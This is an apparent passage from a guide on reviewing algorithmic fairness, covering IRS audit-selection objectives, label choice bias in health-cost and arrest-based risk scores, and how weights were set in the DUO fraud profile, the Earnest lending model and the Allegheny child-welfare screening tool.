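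The classifiers predicted whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200, and the regression models predicted the amount understated. Each model ranked the taxpayers, and the researchers "audited" the top 0.644%, the average audit rate for those years. That rate equals about 1.1 million returns a year across the whole population.

| Model | Money recovered | Audits that found no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
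|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest classifier | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest regression | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up patterns that a linear formula misses. The random forest classifier was better than the linear one at finding people who had made an error, but it recovered half as much money. It selected people almost entirely from lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody from the top fifth, even though the random audits showed that errors become more common and larger as income rises. Black and colleagues suggest that errors by high earners are harder to predict, and that few of them therefore get a score near certainty. Regression moved the audits towards high earners,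 and the audit rate then rose with income across almost the whole income range.

Regression would have raised more money, but about 260,000 of its 1.1 million audits would have reached people with no significant error, compared with about 40,000 under the classifier. A reviewer who wants to spare compliant taxpayers could reasonably prefer the classifier, while one worried about the burden on modest earners could prefer regression.

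When the researchers replaced the limit on the number of audits with a budget of $125 million, ranking by predicted amount recovered only $2.2 billion, because audits of high earners used up the money. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest. The classifier recovered $3.7 billion. Ranking by return per dollar with the regression model recovered $21.1 billion, but it selected low earners almost exclusively.

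The IRS's own practices cause part of that cost difference. It audits most low earners by post and treats a failure to reply as non-compliance. Black and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 75% of EITC postal audits ended in a finding of non-compliance because the taxpayer did not reply, the letter never arrived or the reply was inadequate. Some of these taxpayers may have been entitled to the money the IRS recovered.

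The researchers did not have the IRS's models or its full procedures, so their simulations show what each objective would do but cannot prove why real audits follow their pattern. In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than everyone except those earning nearly $1 million. The linear classifier did not reproduce this, which suggests the cause was some other policy or modelling choice.

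### Tax audits by race

Elzayn and colleagues identified one such choice while studying racial disparities in tax audits. They analysed about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000, and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, a neighbourhood of typically 600 to 3,000 people. Public data show how common each name is among Black people and what share of each neighbourhood is Black. The researchers combined these figures into a probability that the taxpayer is Black using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The method assumes that names and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably untrue, but an alternative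 that used neighbourhood alone gave similar results.

The range of 2.9 to 4.7 comes from using these probabilities in two ways. The lower estimate splits each return between the groups, so someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The higher estimate fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability also face more audits. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

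In the main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the gap came from unequal audit rates between Black and non-Black EITC claimants. Only about a fifth arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants heavily. The researchers then used the random audits to simulate auditing 1.45% of claimants under different objectives.

| Basis for choosing audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
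|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted understated tax of every kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Refundable credits are tax credits that the government pays out even when they exceed the tax owed. A model trained to find overclaimed credits almost reproduced the real gap, while one trained to find all understated tax reversed it.

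The two objectives direct audits to different kinds of taxpayer error. Credit overclaims often involve a child who does not meet the eligibility rules, and audits found that mistake on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers think a lower marriage rate among Black Americans is probably one factor, since the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Hiding income can understate tax by more than the maximum credit, which is the most anyone can overclaim. The largest sums of understated tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

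Here the important choice was which dollars to count. The choice between classification and regression, which mattered so much for income, did not drive the gap. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other non-compliance.

The objective explains only part of the gap in audit rates. If the IRS knew the true overclaims and audited the largest, the rates would be 2.31% and 1.23%, a much smaller gap than the real one. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

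The IRS keeps the details of its algorithm confidential, so the link to its real objective rests partly on public documents, which describe its main EITC audit program as a tool for finding ineligible claims. This is still unusually strong evidence that a reviewer can trace much of a measured gap to one design choice, something Gillis and other critics of input scrutiny have doubted. Tracing the gap required random audits and confidential tax records, and few reviewers will have comparable data.

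### What the IRS changed

L.A. Focus' *Report Finds Blacks Audited Three to Five Times More Than Non-Black Taxpayers* quotes a 2023 letter to the Senate in which IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", which would change the objective. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised far fewer postal audits aimed at refundable credits. It had also adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was piloting two other ways of selecting cases.

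A quota was also part of the objective. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS had been taking a fixed number of cases from incoming returns, whose mix changed over the filing season because late filers differ from early ones. It now adjusts the selection to take the most productive cases.

TIGTA found that the IRS division handling most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model. In one pilot, which began in August 2024, the IRS selects returns for questionable business expenses to test the finding that pursuing larger sums of understated tax would narrow the racial gap. After TIGTA criticised the lack of measurable goals, the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

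Cutting the number of audits doesn't change how the agency chooses them. If the IRS halved the 2014 audit rates for EITC claimants, to 1.50% for Black claimants and 0.52% for others, the gap would shrink from about 2 percentage points to 1, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the difference and the ratio.

More recent figures show that the IRS faces competing pressures. The share of refundable tax breaks it paid out improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, about $28.1 billion, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. This does not prove that fewer audits caused the rise, but it gives the agency a reason to return to its old priority. The agency also has less capacity to audit. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*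 reports that audit collections fell by $3.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. Audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, according to Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*.

### A one-page record of the objective

Writing down an objective precisely is difficult. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 students on a graduate course, all with some training in machine learning, to describe a predictive task and where it might cause harm. One team described its task as assessing "creditworthiness", which no record contains. In a team working on organ transplants, some members described the task as predicting who *would* receive an organ, and others as deciding who *should*. The researchers propose "pipeline cards" to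 help developers consider fairness at each stage of building a system.

A reviewer can use a shorter form that covers only the objective. The right-hand column gives possible entries for the invented lender, based on choices in the earlier examples. Next to each entry, the reviewer should note the supporting document, its date and who made the decision, or write "unknown" where there is no evidence.

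| Entry | What to write down | Invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version, date of the re-scoring check | Personal loans, version 4, checked in March |
| Stated purpose | The institution's exact words | "Responsible lending" |
| Target | Definition, time limit, code that computes it | Repaid in full within two years |
| Loss function | The formula | Squared error |
| Sample weights | Which cases count for more, and why | Defaults count twice because they are expensive |
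| Penalty | Type and strength | None |
| Constraints | Every limit on weights or outcomes | No positive weight on missed payments |
| Selection metric | The metric and the number of candidate models | Profit on held-back records, two candidates |
| Threshold or capacity | The value, the reason for it, calibration by group, implied cost ratio | 0.75, from a 3 to 1 cost estimate; actual ratio 6 to 1 because of the sample weights; calibration by group unknown |
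| Release measure | What a new version must improve, and which versions failed | Total income over three months, including late fees; failed versions unknown |
| Fairness criterion | The named criterion and the latest figures | Statistical parity; approval rates of 60% and 20% |
| Conflicts | Entries that work against the purpose or the criterion | Default costs counted twice; release measure rewards late fees; approval rates far apart |

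## Testing whether the predicted target matches the goal

The one-page record lists the stated purpose just above the target, but the reviewer still has to check that the target is a good substitute for the purpose. The ideal target is the outcome the decision-maker cares about. The data seldom include it, so developers train their models on a substitute. For a fairness review, the substitution matters most when the substitute departs from the ideal target more for some groups than for others, which is called label choice bias.

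### Equal need and unequal cost

Suppose a hospital network offers extra nursing support to its sickest patients and finds them with a model that predicts how much each patient's care will cost next year. Groups A and B have 100 patients each and are equally ill. In group A, each chronic condition leads to £2,000 of care a year. Patients in group B live further from a clinic and find it harder to take time off work, so they get half as much care for the same illness.

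| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| 3 | 30 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| 6 | 20 | £12,000 | £6,000 |

The model's features include last year's costs, so if each patient's costs stay the same from year to year, it predicts them exactly. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of £6,000 or more, which means 50 patients from group A and 20 from group B. Patients in group B need at least six health conditions to qualify, compared with three for those in group A.

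The model predicts cost without error in both groups, so it is perfectly calibrated and would pass an ordinary accuracy check. More data or a better algorithm couldn't help. The problem appears only when the reviewer compares the scores with something other than cost.

In symbols, let R be the score, Y the recorded target and Y* the ideal target, and let E stand for an average. The accuracy check asks whether E[Y | R = r] is the same in both groups at every score r. The test for label choice bias replaces Y with Y*:

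E[Y* | R = r, group A] = E[Y* | R = r, group B]

At a score of £6,000, the average number of conditions is three in group A and six in group B, so the model fails.

### The Playbook's procedure

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, turns this comparison into a procedure. It first distinguishes a wrong target from the more familiar problem of a right target measured less accurately for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, work less well on Black patients, probably because their developers relied mainly on white patients. Basic checks of the training data and of accuracy by group can reveal that kind of failure, but no automatic check can reveal a wrong target, because somebody has to say what the right one would be. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found wrong targets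 far more often in their work with dozens of organisations.

The reviewer first identifies the decision the model informs. In the guide's main example, a manager describes a model as a "risk engine" that helps the team understand its patients, which is too vague to test. Further questioning shows that staff use the scores to fast-track the top few per cent of patients into an extra-help programme. The ideal target is therefore health needs for which extra help would make a difference. The manager doesn't know what the model predicts, but according to the developer's promotional material, it predicts total medical spending over the next year. A reviewer who has the code that computes the target can check that instead.

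The next step is to write down why the two targets might diverge by group. The guide's other examples include:

| Decision | Ideal target | Actual target | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to see first in an emergency department | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of resources, depending on race and insurance |
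| Where a patient goes after hospital | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Limited mobility has a larger impact on people with low incomes |
| Whom to offer preventive care | Onset of a new disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
| How to schedule clinic appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to attending |

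The reviewer needs a measure closer to the ideal target, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The reviewer sorts people into narrow bands by score, averages this measure for each group within each band, and plots the results with 95% confidence intervals. If one group's line is consistently higher, its members must be in greater need to get the same score. The guide also suggests comparing the groups' averages above the cut-off, but that comparison is less reliable because one group may have more members with very high scores.

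The right measure of failure depends on the decision. Places in an extra-help programme are scarce, so the reviewer should compare need at equal scores. In an emergency department, a quick assessment takes few resources, while missing a heart attack can do great harm, so the reviewer should count missed cases. In a study of one hospital, researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then found those conditions in patient records. The existing triage score flagged these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

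### The health-cost algorithm

The best-known application of the test is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), which studied a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and objective, and could see what later happened to the patients.

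The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

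At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

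The two findings fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients even when they were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Less of the money spent on them went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest transport, work and childcare as possible barriers, along with discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of the health system.

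They then simulated a selection without the gap by repeatedly replacing a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but it does not show what a better model would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses that a model would have had to predict.

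Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
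| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so the change would make the model less useful to a hospital that only wanted to identify expensive patients.

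Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. A reviewer should therefore be sceptical of a firm that relies on human review to make up for a poor target.

### What happened to the system

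The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

It is less clear what happened in hospitals. In 2019 the researchers hoped the manufacturer would include the improvements in a future version, but there seems to be no published audit of a revised score in use. In 2021 the *Playbook* described cost prediction as still common among insurers and other organisations that pay for care.

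More recent research has mostly returned to the choice of target. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a new metric, AEquity, on the same three kinds of target. Among high-risk patients, the study found a clear difference between Black and white patients when the target was total or avoidable cost, and no significant difference when it was chronic conditions. This supports the original conclusion but does not show which target any hospital uses today. A reviewer whose client has bought such a tool should ask the vendor what the installed version predicts.

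### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Many American judges consult a risk score when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Ideally, the score would predict future crime, but the records contain only arrests and convictions, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

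The way an institution uses a score can also change what the score predicts. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, describes a Chicago police list that was meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence. Officers allegedly treated it as a list of suspects, and it ended up predicting who would be arrested.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra features can make a model worse when its target is biased, although developers usually assume that they can only improve it. Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods. In each group, 500 people offend every year and 500 never do. Each year the police arrest 80% of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the lightly policed one. Everyone arrested last year will offend again, so the difficult cases are the people who were not arrested.

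| Defendants with no arrest last year | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 600 | 900 |
| Offend this year | 100 (17%) | 400 (44%) |
| Arrested this year | 80 (13%) | 80 (9%) |

Where the police catch most offenders, a clean record is stronger evidence that a person has not offended. People with clean records in the heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere, but they are still more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests will give them higher scores if neighbourhood is one of its features.

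Suppose the court can supervise 800 people. The model first picks the 500 people with an arrest last year, whether or not it uses neighbourhood as a feature. If it uses neighbourhood, it fills the other 300 places from the heavily policed area, and about 50 of them go to offenders. Without neighbourhood, it cannot distinguish between the 1,500 people with clean records, and choosing 300 of them at random reaches about 100 offenders.

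The general result compares the squared error on the true outcome with and without an extra feature:

change in squared error = V − 2C

V measures how much the extra feature spreads out the scores of people who are otherwise alike. C is the covariance between the new scores and the true outcome among those people. It is positive if higher scores go with more actual offending. V cannot be negative, so the feature helps only if C is large enough to outweigh it. In the example, V is 29.5 and C is −4.4, summed over all 2,000 defendants. Adding neighbourhood raises the total squared error from about 462 to 500.

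In the simplest case, where each feature shifts the score by a fixed amount, developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, adding features still generally helps.

The match is hard to test because nobody observes the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 real felony cases from one American county but had to simulate who would go on to commit crimes. Leaving out neighbourhood helped when they assumed people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and hurt when they assumed those people offended sufficiently more. Nobody can tell from the data alone which assumption is right, so a reviewer should ask the developer to defend one.

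Health data provide a firmer test because they include a measure of illness. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data from the 2019 study, the researchers trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

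If the invented hospital's model uses only the number of conditions, it gives everyone with six conditions a score of £9,000, the average of the two groups' costs, and everyone with three a score of £4,500. The programme then takes 20 patients from each group. Adding last year's costs makes the cost predictions perfect but brings back the unfairness. Excluding features can backfire, as Gillis warns, but including them can also backfire when the target is biased.

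### Objections to the test

The closer measure may also be biased. Doctors can record a chronic condition only if the patient comes to see them. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge in the *Playbook* that their health measures are still biased, though less so than cost. Suppose doctors in the invented hospital miss a third of group B's conditions. At a score of £6,000, the reviewer would see four conditions in group B instead of six, still more than the three in group A. If doctors missed half, the reviewer would see three in both groups and wrongly conclude that the score was fair.

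Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what the test can prove. Suppose a measure results from the ideal target, as a blood test result does from illness, and equally ill people get similar results whatever their group. A gap between groups on the measure at equal scores then proves that there is also a gap on the ideal target. If the measure shows no gap, there may still be one on the ideal target, because a noisy measure can hide it. They also warn that improving a model's fit to a biased target, for example by training a separate model for each group, can introduce unfairness.

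A reviewer can reduce the problem by using several measures that are unlikely to share the same flaw, or by collecting new data. One organisation in the *Playbook* wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had the relevant blood test. It trained a model on those who had, used it to score everyone else, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. Like random tax audits, the kits would provide outcomes for people missing from the usual records.

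Another objection is that choosing the ideal target is a value judgement. The manufacturer could reasonably defend predicting cost, since one aim of the programme was to save money. Predicting need is also debatable, because the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones whom extra care would help most. According to the 2019 study, health systems simply assume they are. The test can show whether a system serves the institution's stated purpose, and a reviewer can repeat it for a competing purpose, but it cannot settle which purpose is better.

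Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. Doctors' reviews had little effect on the health scores, which suggests that the connection is sometimes fairly close. But his argument is a good reason to check who received help as well as who got a high score.

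### Who chooses the target

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) develops an argument he first made with Rediet Abebe in 2021 that most definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's goal for granted. He imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no bias because the algorithm maximises profit as intended.

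The company would also pass the test for label choice bias if it named profit as its ideal target. Kasy would instead ask how the decisions affect people's welfare, and give more weight to those who are worse off. A later section covers how to infer from a system's decisions whose welfare it favours. According to *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), Kasy and Abebe also drew attention to how the distribution of power determines who makes such decisions.

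One response is to involve more people in choosing the target. The *Playbook* describes a health plan whose committee of doctors, employers, policymakers and patients wrote a framework for using and buying algorithms. Cofone argues that the people affected should help decide which targets are acceptable, and that firms should always disclose their targets, even when they can keep the rest of a system secret. Disclosure seems more dependable than consultation, because a firm can consult people and then ignore them. If the firm and the affected people disagree about the goal, the reviewer can report results for both versions of the goal.

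### Fairness and accuracy

Cofone argues that whether a fairer model is less accurate, as firms often claim, depends on the outcome used to measure accuracy. The invented hospital's programme has 70 patients, who account for £540,000 of spending and 330 chronic conditions. If the hospital instead took the 35 most expensive patients from each group, the programme would cover £495,000 of spending, which looks like an 8% loss of accuracy. But its patients would still have 330 chronic conditions, so no accuracy is lost if the outcome is need.

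Cofone accepts that a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy can exist if the target is unbiased and closely tracks what the institution cares about, and the fairness criterion does not itself involve accuracy. The last condition is doubtful. He argues that error-rate parity cannot conflict with accuracy because it consists of accuracy measures, but, as noted earlier, forcing error rates to match can make predictions worse. He also concedes that a fairness constraint can correct too much or too little for a biased target, so a reviewer needs some estimate of the size of the bias.

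In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) report evidence that fairness constraints can improve decisions when the outcome variable is biased. They analysed data from COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford. Arrest records cannot show who reoffended, so any estimate of how the constraints affect crime depends on assumptions about how arrests and crimes differ.

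Elzayn and Goldin (2026) reach a compatible conclusion through a different argument in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They show that, for a model that is calibrated overall, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and error imbalance between groups equals a fixed "total unfairness budget". For yes-or-no outcomes, this budget is the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of those without it. Halving the error therefore halves the budget, so a more accurate model is also fairer by this measure. But the budget depends on which outcome the reviewer measures. If the invented hospital's target were "will cost at least £6,000", its model would make no errors and have a budget of zero, but patients in group B would still need twice as many conditions to get a place.

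## Finding out how each weight was set

A model can have a sensible target and still contain a weight that nobody can justify. A weight estimated from 100,000 cases looks the same as one a manager picked in a meeting, but the two need different evidence to justify them.

### Estimated, assigned and agreed weights

An estimated weight comes from training on past cases. To justify it, an institution needs a suitable target, enough relevant cases, and a check on cases kept out of training. The invented lender's weight of −0.30 on a missed payment was estimated from the records of 100 late borrowers and 100 punctual ones. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, is about 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.41 to −0.19. If the records contained only ten late borrowers, six of whom repaid, the estimate would still be −0.30,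 but the interval would run from −0.61 to +0.01. The lender then could not rule out that late borrowers repay as often as punctual ones.

An assigned weight is a number of points that staff choose by judgement. The institution should be able to produce a reason for the weight that was written down before the weight was used, and later results from randomly chosen cases that support that reason.

People set an agreed weight by deciding how much competing aims should count, such as saving the sickest patient or the one likely to live longest after treatment. Past outcomes cannot show how much each aim should count, so accurate prediction cannot justify the weight. The reviewer needs to know who took part in the decision, what they were asked, how the organisers turned the answers into numbers, and who could change the result.

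### Tracing a weight step by step

A weight passes through up to seven steps, and each can change who gains from it.

| Step | Question to ask | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | Which features did the builders consider, and whom do the data cover? | The records cover only people who use public services |
| Inclusion decision | Which rule or person kept this feature in? | A cut-off nobody can explain, or no sign-off |
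| Encoding and grouping | How does a raw entry become a number, and who drew the bands? | Missing data count against a person, or a trivial difference moves someone into another band |
| Estimation or assignment | Which cases produced the number, or who chose it and on what evidence? | No calculation reproduces the number and no memo explains it |
| Rounding | How far is the weight in use from the original estimate? | Decisions change when the reviewer restores the original figure |
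| Manual overrides | Who can change a weight, score or decision, and must they give a reason? | Staff keep no reasons, or override more often for one group |
| Version history | When did the weight change, and why? | Nobody has rechecked the weight since launch |

Rounding a weight can change a lending decision. Suppose the invented lender's training produced a weight of 0.016 for each year at the current address, and someone rounded it to 0.02 to make the formula tidier. The applicant with six years at her address scored 0.77 and got the loan. With the original weight she would have scored 0.746, just under the threshold of 0.75. The rounding favours people who have lived longer at their current address, and the lender has no evidence for the extra points.

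If a model has too many features to trace them all, the reviewer should start with those that differ most between groups.

### Points based on experience: the DUO risk profile

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used assigned weights to look for fraud. Students who live away from home get a larger grant, and some claim it while living with their parents. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), DUO used simple rules from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check, based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Vocational students got a higher risk score than students at universities of applied sciences, who got a higher score than those at research universities. Younger students and those living closer to their parents also got higher scores.

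DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the profile drew on the "experience" of DUO's investigators. That experience was skewed. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes a report by the accountancy firm PwC, which found warnings from as early as 2010 that DUO's staff were mainly picking vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. The warnings did not lead anyone to re-examine the profile.

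Experience of this kind can make inspectors see a pattern that does not exist. Suppose they visit 200 vocational students and 50 university students, and 10% of each group are misusing the grant. They will catch 20 vocational students and five university students. If they rely on memory, they will think fraud is mostly a vocational problem, although the risk is the same in both groups. As with tax audits, random checks would correct this impression. DUO's internal investigation eventually found that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to support that part of the score.

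The first figures on who was affected came from journalists, who spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 97% involved students with ethnic minority roots, but students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those accused. DUO had no data on migration background, so *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an investigation it commissioned from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, had to do without them.

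In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands gave Algorithm Audit group totals on the origins of more than 300,000 students, covering five years between 2014 and 2022. The foundation analysed these totals in an addendum to look for bias at each stage of the process. The risk profile disproportionately selected students with a non-European migration background, and *DUO CUB*, the foundation's summary of the project, traces this to the points for vocational education and for living near one's parents. Staff then widened the gap when they picked students by hand from those the profile had flagged. The education minister told parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

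DUO never tested its distance rule, which probably seemed like common sense because a student who rents a room two streets from her parents might well be living with them. The rule needed testing because an honest student also has less reason to move far away if her parents already live in a university city. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that DUO had given some students higher scores without proper justification and had failed to evaluate the algorithm, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

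The minister had withdrawn the profile in June 2023 and told DUO to check students at random. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB* also records that a Dutch court threw out evidence obtained through the discriminatory checks, and that the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. A state commission advised the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether and use random checks or check everyone instead (Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*).

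### A college's default rate: the Earnest settlement

Earnest, an American student-loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices. It denied the state's allegations and admitted no breach of the law. The settlement text, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans as a "scorecard", for which people at the company selected the variables and weights they thought would predict default.

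One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often a college's borrowers default on their loans. Earnest converted it into a subscore that counted towards the applicant's total, and a higher total earned a lower interest rate. The variable stayed in the model until 13 September 2017. The settlement does not publish the weight, so an outsider cannot work out how much attending a particular college affected an applicant's interest rate.

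The state alleged that the subscore made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, both in approvals and in loan terms. A college's default rate reflects how other former students repaid their loans, so two graduates with the same income, debts and payment record could get different offers. A lender might answer that the rate helps predict future earnings in a way the applicant's own record doesn't yet. The lender could test this by comparing applicants with similar records from different colleges. According to the state, Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether a variable would predict default, and it never tested its models, or the effect of particular weighted inputs, for disparate impact.

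Company policy required the compliance officer to receive a written certification that each new lending criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received one. Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model's decisions and prices without recording why, for example to give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

The state also alleged that Earnest built a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Weights estimated from past decisions can reproduce weights that someone assigned. For example, a model trained on decisions that penalised applicants from certain colleges can learn the penalty even if the default rate is not one of its features. When documents describe a weight as "estimated", a reviewer should therefore ask whether the model was trained to predict an outcome, such as repayment, or somebody's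 earlier decision.

When it announced the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said Earnest must stop using the variable. Earnest must also keep a yearly inventory of each model's training data, parameters and dates of use, which would give a future reviewer most of a version history.

### Technical choices as policy: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used estimated weights since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. It converts this into a score from 1 to 20, in which each number covers about 5% of the children in the development data. (State law requires an investigation for reports of abuse or severe neglect, whatever the score.)

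The developers documented their choices unusually well. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes how they started with more than 800 candidate features from records of child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and mental-health services. They fitted a model and dropped every feature with a t-ratio below 1.6. The t-ratio is the weight divided by its standard error, so a high value means chance alone is unlikely to explain the weight. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples, each with 30% of the cases, and kept the features with a t-ratio above 2.2. This left 112 features across two models, one predicting removal and the other a further report to the hotline.

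The developers called the cut-offs "rather arbitrary" and said they chose them by trial and error. A cut-off of 1.6 is lenient, because if 800 features had no real link to the outcome, about 88 would pass by chance. Whether a feature is kept can also depend on the cut-off. In the lender's records with only ten late borrowers, the t-ratio for a missed payment is 1.9 (ignoring the sign), so the feature would pass at 1.6 and fail at 2.2.

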